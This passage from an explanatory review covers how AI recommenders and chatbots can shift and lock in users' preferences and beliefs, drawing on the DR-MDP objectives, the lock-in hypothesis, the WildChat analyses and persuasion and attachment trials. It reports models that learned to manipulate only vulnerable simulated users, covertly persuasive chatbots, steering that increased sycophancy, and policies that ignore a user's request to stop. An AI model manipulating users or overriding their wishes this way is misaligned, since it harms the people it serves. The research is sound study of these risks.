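| Bob's state at the next step | Influenced | Natural |

Under the real-time reward objective, designers score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step and add up the scores over H steps. The objective is the sum of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), where θt is Bob's cognitive state at step t. Starting with natural Bob, the first step of influence scores −100 and each of the other H − 1 steps scores 100, for a total of 100(H − 2). Doing nothing scores 10H, so influence scores higher from three steps onwards, when the totals are 100 and 30. Over ten steps, the totals are 800 and 100.

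Nobody has to intend this result. A recommender that maximises clicks over time optimises roughly the same objective, because each click reflects what the person wants when they click. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard learning algorithm also found a policy that changed simulated users' preferences.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions who can change from the original to the new one but never back. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change, because a permanent gain eventually outweighs any one-off loss. For example, if the change loses 1,000 points once and then adds one point a day, the total gain exceeds the loss in under three years.

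These totals treat a point from influenced Bob as worth the same as a point from natural Bob, which is debatable. One could argue that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, natural Bob should score it much lower than −100. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and the mathematics doesn't determine where either should stop.

A system that plans only one step ahead would not influence natural Bob, because doing so carries an immediate penalty of 100. If Bob were already influenced, however, the system would keep him that way, because leaving him alone carries the same immediate penalty. Short horizons can also encourage clickbait, which gains a click now but loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

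### Reward lock-in

An apparently safer approach is to measure what Bob wants at the start and judge every later step by that. Under this initial-reward objective, the system gains nothing by making Bob easier to please, because his later opinions don't count. If designers measure natural Bob, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps scores −100H and doing nothing scores 10H, so the system does nothing.

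If they measure Bob after the system has influenced him, the same objective favors continued influence, which now scores 100H, while doing nothing scores −100H. Suppose Bob then returns to his natural state by chance and asks the system to stop. The best policy is to ignore him and influence him again, because the influenced Bob's scores still determine what counts as success. This is reward lock-in, in which a system keeps one person's preferences in a particular state because its training objective rewards it for doing so.

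Measuring Bob's preferences again every few months may not get him out of the influenced state. If the system has kept him there until the next measurement, he will ask to stay. A company risks the same error if it surveys people who have used its assistant for two years and trains the next version on their answers. Training on answers they gave before they started using the assistant would avoid this, but could hold them to preferences they had outgrown for good reasons.

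### A trap made by the person and the policy together

If the system always influences Bob, he stays in the influenced state with probability 1, so that state is absorbing. If the system does nothing, he leaves at the next step. If it influences him with probability 0.99 at each step, he stays for 100 steps on average. Bob's psychology is the same in all three cases, so whether the state is absorbing depends on the system's policy as well as on him.

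A log of Bob's behaviour under the first policy would show no change, and researchers could not tell from it whether he would recover if the system stopped. To find out, they have to change what the system does, for example by withholding the material from randomly chosen users for a month, and see who changes back.

The models predict different results for such a trial. Bob recovers at once. In Jiang and colleagues' model, a user's interest in an item stops changing when the system stops showing it, so users neither recover nor get worse. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead assumes that people who cut back on recommended content drift back towards their original opinions. Even if nobody recovered in the trial, another policy, such as offering alternatives, might still work.

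Behaviour can also persist because the system has changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a one-week experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost ended for each user once one of these videos appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 controls.

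Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues argue that the videos revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had underestimated, so it kept showing related content. If they are right, the lasting change was mainly in the feed, and a detector based only on hours of use could misclassify it as a lasting change in the users. Resetting the recommender's record for a random half of the users would test this directly.

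Even a small change in policy can turn an absorbing state into one that people leave. *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks* (Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca, 2026) shows this for the popularity of competing channels, so it concerns population lock-in more than individual preferences. In the model, users pay attention to what their contacts like, what is already popular and, to some extent, quality. If quality has no weight and everyone can influence everyone else, directly or indirectly, all users end up following one channel forever.

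Any positive weight on quality removes that absorbing state, but a very small weight leaves a near-absorbing one. In one example with 20 users and three channels, complete agreement on the best channel lasts about 50 steps on average when quality has a weight of 0.001, and about five steps when the weight is 0.01. Reserving a small share of recommendations for every channel also makes permanent agreement impossible.

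Whether a state is absorbing can also depend on the person, since one system can treat people differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved appropriately with the others. A trial that changed the system for a few hundred typical users could easily miss an absorbing state that affects only a vulnerable minority.

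### Corruption, growth and eight objectives

Even if we find that Bob would recover, we still have to decide whether he should. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because his two reward functions favor opposite policies.

In the next example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. She then wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and will resent it. If the trainer stops, she becomes tired again. The scores and transitions are all the same as in Bob's case.

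Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana. No formula that uses only the DR-MDP can recommend both, because the two cases give it identical inputs. Carroll and colleagues accept that the equations leave out facts that matter, but doubt that designers could put everything relevant into the reward functions. A detector can supplement reward functions with direct evidence about deception or health, provided someone decides how much each should count. Kanwal and Tran likewise conclude that alignment is underdetermined until someone specifies which of a person's changing preferences matter.

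Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of making that choice, each of which gives an AI system a different objective.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Best policy if Bob starts natural | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each step | Influence | Rewards making him easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Influence | Rewards any change he ends up approving |
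| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Do nothing | Can lock in his starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | Do nothing | Can still cause harmful changes in other cases |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each step, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Do nothing | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, for the next step only | Do nothing | Keeps him influenced if he already is |
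| Privileged reward | A set that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Designers may choose wrongly |
| ParetoUD | All those he could have, each of which must rate the policy no worse than inaction | Do nothing | Often allows only inaction |

All eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful in some settings. Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a response after reading it, so a response that changes the rater's mind by flattery can score well. Natural shifts reward protects Bob but not Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek has always wanted to be a poet, but he wouldn't pursue it without the system's encouragement and would hate the life if he did. Because he would keep his ambition without the system, this objective pushes him into poetry. ParetoUD is safer,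 but it would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana, because she objects when she is tired.

Carroll and colleagues reached this result with a few very simple examples, in which they knew every preference and how it would change. One counterexample is enough to show that an objective can fail, but it doesn't show how often the objective would fail with real users. Designers could still use different objectives in different settings. For instance, they could allow a fitness app to nudge people who signed up for nudges, but not allow a news feed to change anyone's politics.

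## The lock-in hypothesis and the diversity of ChatGPT users' messages

A chatbot could narrow the beliefs of a whole population without tailoring anything to individual users. Companies train chatbots partly on what people write, people absorb what chatbots tell them, and companies then train new versions on what those people write next. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) proposed that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly shift. They supported the hypothesis with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of more than 800,000 ChatGPT conversations. The hypothesis concerns population lock-in, unlike reward lock-in, which concerns one person's preferences.

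### Counting the same evidence twice

In the mathematical model, N agents (a chatbot and its N − 1 users) try to estimate an unknown number μ. At every step, each agent makes a new, noisy observation of μ. The users are also told the chatbot's beliefs, and the chatbot is told all the users' beliefs, but the users aren't told one another's.

A trust matrix W records how much each agent relies on the others. A weight of 0 means ignoring another agent's belief, 1 means giving it as much credit as one's own, and 0.1 means counting only a tenth of the confidence the other agent reports. With two users, the matrix is:

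| | Trust in chatbot | Trust in user A | Trust in user B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User A | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| User B | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

Here λ₁ is how strongly users' views shape the chatbot through training, and λ₂ is how much users trust the chatbot. If p is the confidence agents have gained from their own observations and q is their total confidence, then q at the next step equals p + Wq. Each agent's belief is an average of its own observations and the beliefs it has heard, weighted by confidence.

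Suppose 100 users each have one unit of evidence, and trust is 0.2 in both directions. The chatbot collects 100 × 0.2 = 20 units from them, and each user then counts 20 × 0.2 = 4 units from the chatbot. So far, users have mostly learned what other people really observed. In the next round, the chatbot mistakenly treats those 4 units from every user as new evidence, and each user receives 16. Users make the same mistake by treating the chatbot as an independent source.

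Each round trip multiplies the old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, which is 4 in this example. If this number is above 1, confidence in old evidence grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a constant rate. New observations then matter less and less, and beliefs freeze at a value that depends on chance variation in the early ones. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs then have zero probability of settling on the true value. If the number is 1 or less, everyone's belief converges on the truth.

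With 101 agents, trust only has to exceed 0.1 in both directions, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a chatbot with a hundred million users may not pass the threshold as easily as its size suggests. A poll of five million people may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends. If training gave each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), so that the chatbot simply averaged its users, beliefs would lock in only if λ₂ exceeded 1, meaning that users trusted the chatbot more than themselves.

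"False" here also includes any belief that differs from μ, however slightly. The theorem shows that beliefs won't settle on exactly μ, but not how far off they will be. With 101 agents and trust of 0.11 in both directions, the equations imply that the final error is typically about 3% of the error in one person's single observation, because the early errors of 100 people largely cancel out. The danger is greater if those errors share a cause, such as a misleading report that everyone read. The group would then become confident in the same mistake, and better observations could no longer correct it.

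In the equations, lock-in lasts only as long as users trust the chatbot. Each user keeps a private estimate based only on their own observations, and this estimate continues to approach the truth. If a user's trust in the chatbot fell to zero, their overall belief would return to the private estimate at the next step. Real people may find it harder to recover, since few keep a separate record of what they would have believed without the chatbot.

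### A simulation with 100 simulated people

Qiu and colleagues then had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The opinions were on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same language model, and updated their opinions. They believed the authority was an expert, but it got its views from them.

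On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the Ginsburg question, they began in two opposing clusters and ended close together after 200 rounds.

The instructions made this outcome more likely by telling the simulated people that the authority had expertise and requiring them to take an unambiguous position in fewer than ten words. Nobody received new evidence from outside the group. Language models may also converge more readily than people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on networks that revised stories, in which AI-only groups lost diversity while mixed groups of people and AI systems kept a better balance.

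### What WildChat users wrote about

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. Users got free access in exchange for sharing what they wrote. The version the researchers analysed has 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same text as many others, because most of these probably came from automated programs.

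A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "prenatal checkup" or "conspiracy theory". The researchers arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion, which they called value-laden.

They measured how widely users' concepts were spread across the tree with a score called lineage diversity:

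D = 1 − log(average of |T| / |T_uv|) / log|T|

Here |T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and |T_uv| is the number in the smallest branch that contains both u and v, two concepts drawn at random from the messages. Suppose the tree has 10,000 concepts, and "baptism" and "prayer" share a branch of 100. Their ratio, |T|/|T_uv|, is then 100. "Baptism" and "tariffs" share only the whole tree, so their ratio is 1. D would be 1 − log 100 / log 10,000 = 0.5 if every pair were like the first, and 1 if every pair were like the second. With half of each, the average ratio is 50.5 and D is 0.57, much closer to 0.5 than to 1. The score is therefore especially sensitive to clusters of closely related concepts.

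Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. The diversity of all concepts fell for both models. The researchers considered whether users had moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, but concluded that this wouldn't explain the opposite trends in value-laden concepts.

Their second test looked for sudden changes when the site switched to a new model version. In a regression kink design, researchers fit separate curves to the data before and after a date, then check whether the slope changes abruptly at that date. Most other influences, such as the gradual arrival of new kinds of users, should change the slope smoothly. WildChat covers one update of GPT-4 and two of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the slope turned significantly downwards at all three, but the result for the second GPT-3.5-turbo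 update depended on the measure, and one alternative pointed towards more diversity (p = 0.06).

To check whether individuals had changed, the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users and estimated the effect of each additional update on the diversity of a user's concepts. They adjusted for the date, the user's language, message length and other differences. The estimated effect was negative on all six measures.

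| Measure of diversity | p-value |
|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, value-laden concepts (main measure) | 0.07 |
| Lineage diversity, all concepts, without templated messages | 0.35 |
| Lineage diversity, all concepts | 0.50 |
| Depth diversity, based on how high in the tree two concepts' branches join | 0.98 |
| Topic entropy, or how evenly concepts are spread over topics | 0.035 |
| Jaccard distance, or how few topics two conversations share | 0.030 |

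Only the last two are significant at the 5% level, and neither would remain so after a standard correction for testing six measures, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. That correction is too strict for measures that overlap this much, but the overlap also makes six negative results much weaker evidence than six independent studies.

### Other explanations for less varied messages

Lineage diversity measures the topics people write about, which may not reflect their values. If every user who opposed abortion came to support it, the concept "abortion" would appear as often as before and the score wouldn't change. A user might also ask about six religions and believe in none of them. Qiu and colleagues reply that a loss of diversity is weaker than lock-in but is an early sign of it, as it was in their simulation. But the simulation tracked people's positions on one question, while the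 WildChat analysis tracked the range of subjects users raised, so the simulation doesn't show that fewer subjects lead to fewer positions.

Users may simply have learned what the tool is good for. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months. Between the first and last quarters of a user's active days, the number of different purposes and subject areas fell by roughly 10% to 30%. People who try a chatbot for recipes, poems and tax questions may keep using it only for the recipes. Habits also form quickly. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that users settled into ways of phrasing requests within three to five sessions and kept reusing them long afterwards.

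Qiu and colleagues' use of update dates is a strength of their design, because gradual learning wouldn't produce a sudden change on the day of an update. They also looked for lasting effects in individual users, to exclude a brief rush to try out a new version. However, an update can permanently change what a chatbot does well, how it phrases its answers and what it refuses to discuss. Any of these changes could affect what people write without affecting what they value. The update dates can't separate these effects from the effect of training on newer human data.

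The mix of users may also have changed. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much as individual users did, mainly because newcomers behaved differently. WildChat is especially vulnerable to this problem. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found that nearly 95% of users in a later, larger version of the dataset had only one conversation. WildChat also identifies users only by a scrambled form of their internet address, so several people may be counted as one user, or one person as two. The analysis of individual users avoids most of the turnover, but it covered only 181 users on the main measure.

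Statistical tests on trends over time can also find changes that never happened. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) built artificial monthly data with no change at the date of interest, and their test still found a significant change 10% to 15% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Qiu and colleagues used a different design, but it would still be useful to run their kink test on dozens of dates without an update and see how often it finds a downturn. They call their results early-stage evidence and write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops". In their plain-language summary for the conference, they go further and suggest that interaction with AI could be making people's collective thoughts more uniform.

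### Later studies of users and texts

Nobody seems to have repeated the test around model updates on another company's records. The closest study is Hicke and Tomlinson's, which also analysed the larger version of WildChat. In WildChat, unlike in Copilot, light and moderate users explored more purposes and subjects over time, and the most active users showed no significant change.

Karnam and colleagues found that the topics people discussed with ChatGPT broadened over time rather than narrowed. They collected the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people, about 138,000 conversations in total. The average Shannon diversity of a person's topics rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If the researchers used natural logarithms, that is like going from about three equally common topics to between five and six. But they accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least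 90 days, so they missed anyone who tried ChatGPT for one purpose and gave up. People who consult a chatbot about more parts of life might also come to depend on it more, which is partly how Karnam and colleagues interpret the increase.

Studies of what people produce with AI more often find that their work becomes more similar. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 19 studies which found that using AI had a small but statistically significant homogenising effect, stronger when the task limited what people could come up with. However, people's wording can become more similar without their ideas doing so. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 programs submitted to Kaggle, a site for data science contests. After ChatGPT's release, the programs grew more alike in details such as variable names, but not in their approach to the problem. Burtch's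 explanation is that people converge on the choices they leave to the AI but not on those they make themselves. If that is right, people's values are at risk of converging mainly when they let a chatbot decide what matters as well as how to say it.

Some reports of homogenisation are measurement errors. In an earlier study, Liu found that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' changed much less. Liu and Shu then replaced each of the same 6 million comments with a random comment of the same length, which reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. The language model behind the original measure rated longer texts as more alike regardless of content. Conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and then stopped shortening, which looked like a break in the similarity trend. Qiu and colleagues used different measures and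 adjusted for message length in their analysis of individual users, but not in their tests at update dates.

News can have a similar effect. In the Reddit data, comments became more alike in the week of a major political event and the week after, because people were discussing the same thing, and the effect was gone by the sixth week. One of the largest spikes in similarity came in the week of 7 October 2023, which WildChat covers. Opinions can also converge without AI. After correcting for length, Liu and Shu found that the distance between left-wing and right-wing comments in one forum fell by 88% between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT was widely used.

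None of these studies shows that a loss of diversity is permanent. The most relevant evidence would come from taking the AI away. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people's work stayed more alike after they lost AI help. This suggests that the effect can outlast the use of AI in creative tasks, but it provides little evidence about values.

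### Why populations and individuals need different evidence

Diversity in a population can be high even if nobody can change their mind. Suppose 100 people are split evenly among ten worldviews, and none of them will ever leave theirs. Every measure of diversity would be high. Conversely, if all 100 spend a month discussing the same war, diversity collapses even though each of them can still change their mind.

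Personalised chatbots make this a practical problem. Qiu and colleagues note that tailoring a chatbot to each user would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. People could then get stuck in different beliefs, and the population might even look more diverse as this happened. In their equations, a chatbot that learns from a single user has N − 1 = 1, so the loop amplifies beliefs only if λ₁λ₂ is above 1. For that, the user or the chatbot, or both, would have to treat the other as more confident than it reports being, as a chatbot might when it repeats a user's guess as an established fact.

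To detect population lock-in, researchers could survey different people each year, provided they ask about positions as well as topics. They would also need to check whether minority views recover when new evidence appears or the chatbot changes. Detecting an absorbing state in one person requires repeated records of that person, which WildChat lacks for most of its users.

Qiu and colleagues point out that AI companies could run much better tests because they can randomly assign users to different systems. A company could delay an update for some users and compare their stated views with those of users who got it on time. It could then return some of the updated users to the old version. If their views moved back, the change was reversible, but if they didn't, the company still couldn't tell an absorbing state from a considered change of mind.

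## Randomised trials of repeated chatbot use

Experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots can show whether the conversations change what people value or want. Such a change matters for detecting absorbing states only if it outlasts the conversation or makes the person more likely to return for another. A change that fades within an hour can't keep anyone in a particular state unless similar conversations repeatedly renew it.

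### Value priorities after one conversation

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values directly. The researchers gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay in one that suited the person's partner. After each one, participants wrote advice and filled in part of a standard values questionnaire.

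Only the second dilemma involved AI. Three groups of 50 discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and a fourth group read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The main outcome was personal focus, the weight people gave to achievement, power and independence relative to tradition, security and concern for others.

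On a six-point scale, personal focus rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points more in the chatbot groups than among the readers (d = 0.37 to 0.51, conventionally a small to medium effect). After the third dilemma, which participants handled without AI, the differences from the readers were close to zero. The session took about half an hour.

However, the chatbot groups still showed nearly 60% of their earlier movement on a summary measure of how far each group's average values had moved. The gap between them and the readers closed partly because the readers had also drifted towards personal focus, perhaps from working through three similar dilemmas. Without the readers as a comparison group, the effect would have appeared to fade much less.

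Participants' ratings of the chatbot's quality, likeability and trustworthiness did not predict who shifted. Seven such ratings together explained 7.5% of the variation, which could easily be due to chance. However, a sample of 150 chatbot users may be too small to detect a modest link.

A temporary shift in values can have lasting consequences. Someone who accepts a job during a half hour when ambition matters more to them than usual may live with that decision for years, even if their values return to normal the same day.

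### Moral judgements two weeks later

Some changes last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of scenarios such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a neutral chatbot. The first chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below.

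| Scenarios | Before | Just after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot (the same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both shifts were still there two weeks later. They seemed to have strengthened since the conversation, but the increase was not statistically significant. Views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed less consistently.

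The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, which is also where extreme ratings tend to drift when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. The neutral scenarios started near the middle, so scenarios with equally extreme starting ratings would have been a more convincing control.

The effects in the two experiments may have differed in durability because the experiments measured different things. Teng and colleagues asked about the same scenarios again, so participants could remember the conclusion they had reached. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and asked about general priorities. A person could keep a more forgiving view of one manager without caring any less about fairness.

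### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot to test whether a company could change its users' opinions over months, in conversations about other things. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

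Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support, respectively.

Most of the covert group received very little persuasion. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of their conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. When it came up, the sentences that named it totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. This rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, since the estimated effect on people who did receive a persuasive message was still only 0.068.

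Part of the gap may be due to timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but someone in the covert group might have gone weeks since the last mention. The covert effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the final week. An effect that fades would produce this pattern, although Velez and colleagues caution that people with recent openings may differ from the rest in other ways. Nobody measured how long the 21-point effect lasted.

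The covert effect did not grow over the eight weeks. People whose earlier conversations suggested more opportunities to mention basic income received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Even this group averaged fewer than two conversations containing such messages, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of daily persuasion.

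A side experiment gives a rough idea of how quickly opinions recover. Participants discussed social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. If fading is steady, half the shift would be gone in about four weeks, but the three-week estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with almost complete fading or none.

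An effect that fades can still keep someone in place if the persuasion continues. Suppose a weekly conversation always moved a person by 0.168 standard deviations and about 16% of the accumulated shift faded each week, as those two figures imply. The shift would level off at about 1.1 standard deviations, where each conversation adds as much as fades in a week. The person would look stuck while the conversations continued, but would lose half the shift within four weeks of stopping. Real people would probably respond less to the twentieth conversation than to the first, so 1.1 is an upper estimate.

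The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it. Teng and colleagues had concluded that their participants were unaware of being influenced, but they based this on ratings of how likeable and convincing the chatbots were. Velez and colleagues asked directly whether the chatbot was trying to persuade people, and some participants had noticed that it was.

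### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a chatbot has more influence over users it remembers. The 992 participants discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no personal information about them, a second group's received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

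From day to day, participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice. Personalisation did not make closeness grow faster. Akbulut and colleagues therefore attribute these changes mainly to repeated exposure.

Every group used a chatbot, so some of the increase could have come from taking part in a study or spending a week thinking about relationships. The analysis also excluded the people who started but did not complete all five sessions, about a tenth of the total, and people who disliked the chatbot had more reason to drop out. A group that discussed the same topics with a person would have helped isolate the effect of AI.

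By the end, participants in the first two groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice than at the start. Those whose chatbot used the questionnaire profile did not show this decline. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a bank of personal data feels more like a machine and so is a less natural substitute for a friend, but they did not test this. Participants as a whole also became more accepting of friendship with chatbots and of telling them intimate things. The study ended on the fifth day, so it does not show whether these attitudes last. If they do, they would make it easier to return to a chatbot and harder to turn to a person.

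### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied wanting and liking separately over four weeks. They varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, and showing interest in the user's life.

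The researchers used a steering vector to control how relationship-seeking the chatbot's replies were. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. The researchers trained a vector v for Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, on pairs of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding replies. Adding v to the activations at one layer made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. During the trial, they changed the activations from a to a + λv, where the dose λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

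Using the vector works better than written instructions because users can't easily talk the chatbot out of its assigned manner. In a test with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. But the vector also affected sycophancy, or agreeing with users whatever the facts. On benchmark questions, the sycophancy rate rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but its effects could still come partly from agreement instead of warmth.

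In the repeated arm, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for a month. Of the 1,996 who began, 91% completed the month. Another 1,506 people, in the single-exposure arm, had one session and a follow-up about a month later. Within each arm, the researchers randomly assigned the dose, whether people discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered previous conversations. They did not randomly assign people to the two arms, so comparisons between the arms are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

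The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (positive λ) with the relationship-avoiding ones (negative λ) in the repeated arm.

| Outcome | Difference between seeking and avoiding versions |
|---|---|
| Engagingness | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
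| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Engagingness, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of about 0.5. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their chatbot at a dose of 0.28.

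Participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Separation distress, the sadness people felt when the week's conversations ended, rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all versions, and faster at higher doses. People's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.70 points a week.

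This decline could be consistent with the growing closeness that Akbulut and colleagues found over five days. Kirk and colleagues first measured these feelings at the end of the first week, so they would have missed the early rise if closeness grows for a few days and then slowly fades.

At the end of the month, participants could finish the study or spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-session arm said goodbye. Some of this is probably politeness, but those who said goodbye also reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (66 points against 36).

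After four weeks of repeated use, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were more likely to say they would seek AI companionship. In the single-exposure arm, this difference was not significant a month later.

The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social ties into two scores, and the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot had no discernible effect on either. These versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

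### Wanting more and liking less

Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction would lead us to look for wanting that rises while liking falls, which suggests a process that could reinforce itself. Kirk and colleagues found this combination in 23% of participants and describe it as a signal of dependency forming. Relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot led to about one extra case for every 23 people. Among people who discussed emotional topics with these versions, there was one extra case for every 11, compared with people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding version.

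Engagingness fell by only 0.17 points a session for the relationship-seeking versions, or about 3 points over the month, and rose by 0.19 points a session for the relationship-avoiding versions. Slightly more than half of the relationship-seeking versions' lost advantage therefore came from people finding the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging over time.

The rise in separation distress came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. They were asked whether they were sad that their conversations were finished "this week", which on the last Friday meant finished for good. Someone finishing an enjoyable evening class might also say they were sad without having come to need the class more. The 23% figure also depends on these ratings, because it includes everyone whose liking trended down and whose distress trended up, however slightly.

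The intention to seek companionship is better evidence of wanting because it concerns future behaviour, and because the researchers compared randomly assigned versions of the chatbot and adjusted for participants' initial intentions. Stated intentions can still be wrong, as the cocaine users who pressed one button more often than they realised show. The researchers couldn't check these intentions against voluntary use because they paid participants to keep a fixed schedule.

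For the same reason, the trial cannot show that a state is absorbing. Participants who kept returning may have wanted the money, and the few who dropped out may have been busy. The researchers shut the chatbot down when the month ended and did not report what participants did next, such as whether they found another AI companion. Even if the sessions had been voluntary, four weeks would have been too short to show that nobody leaves the state.

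### Preferring AI to people

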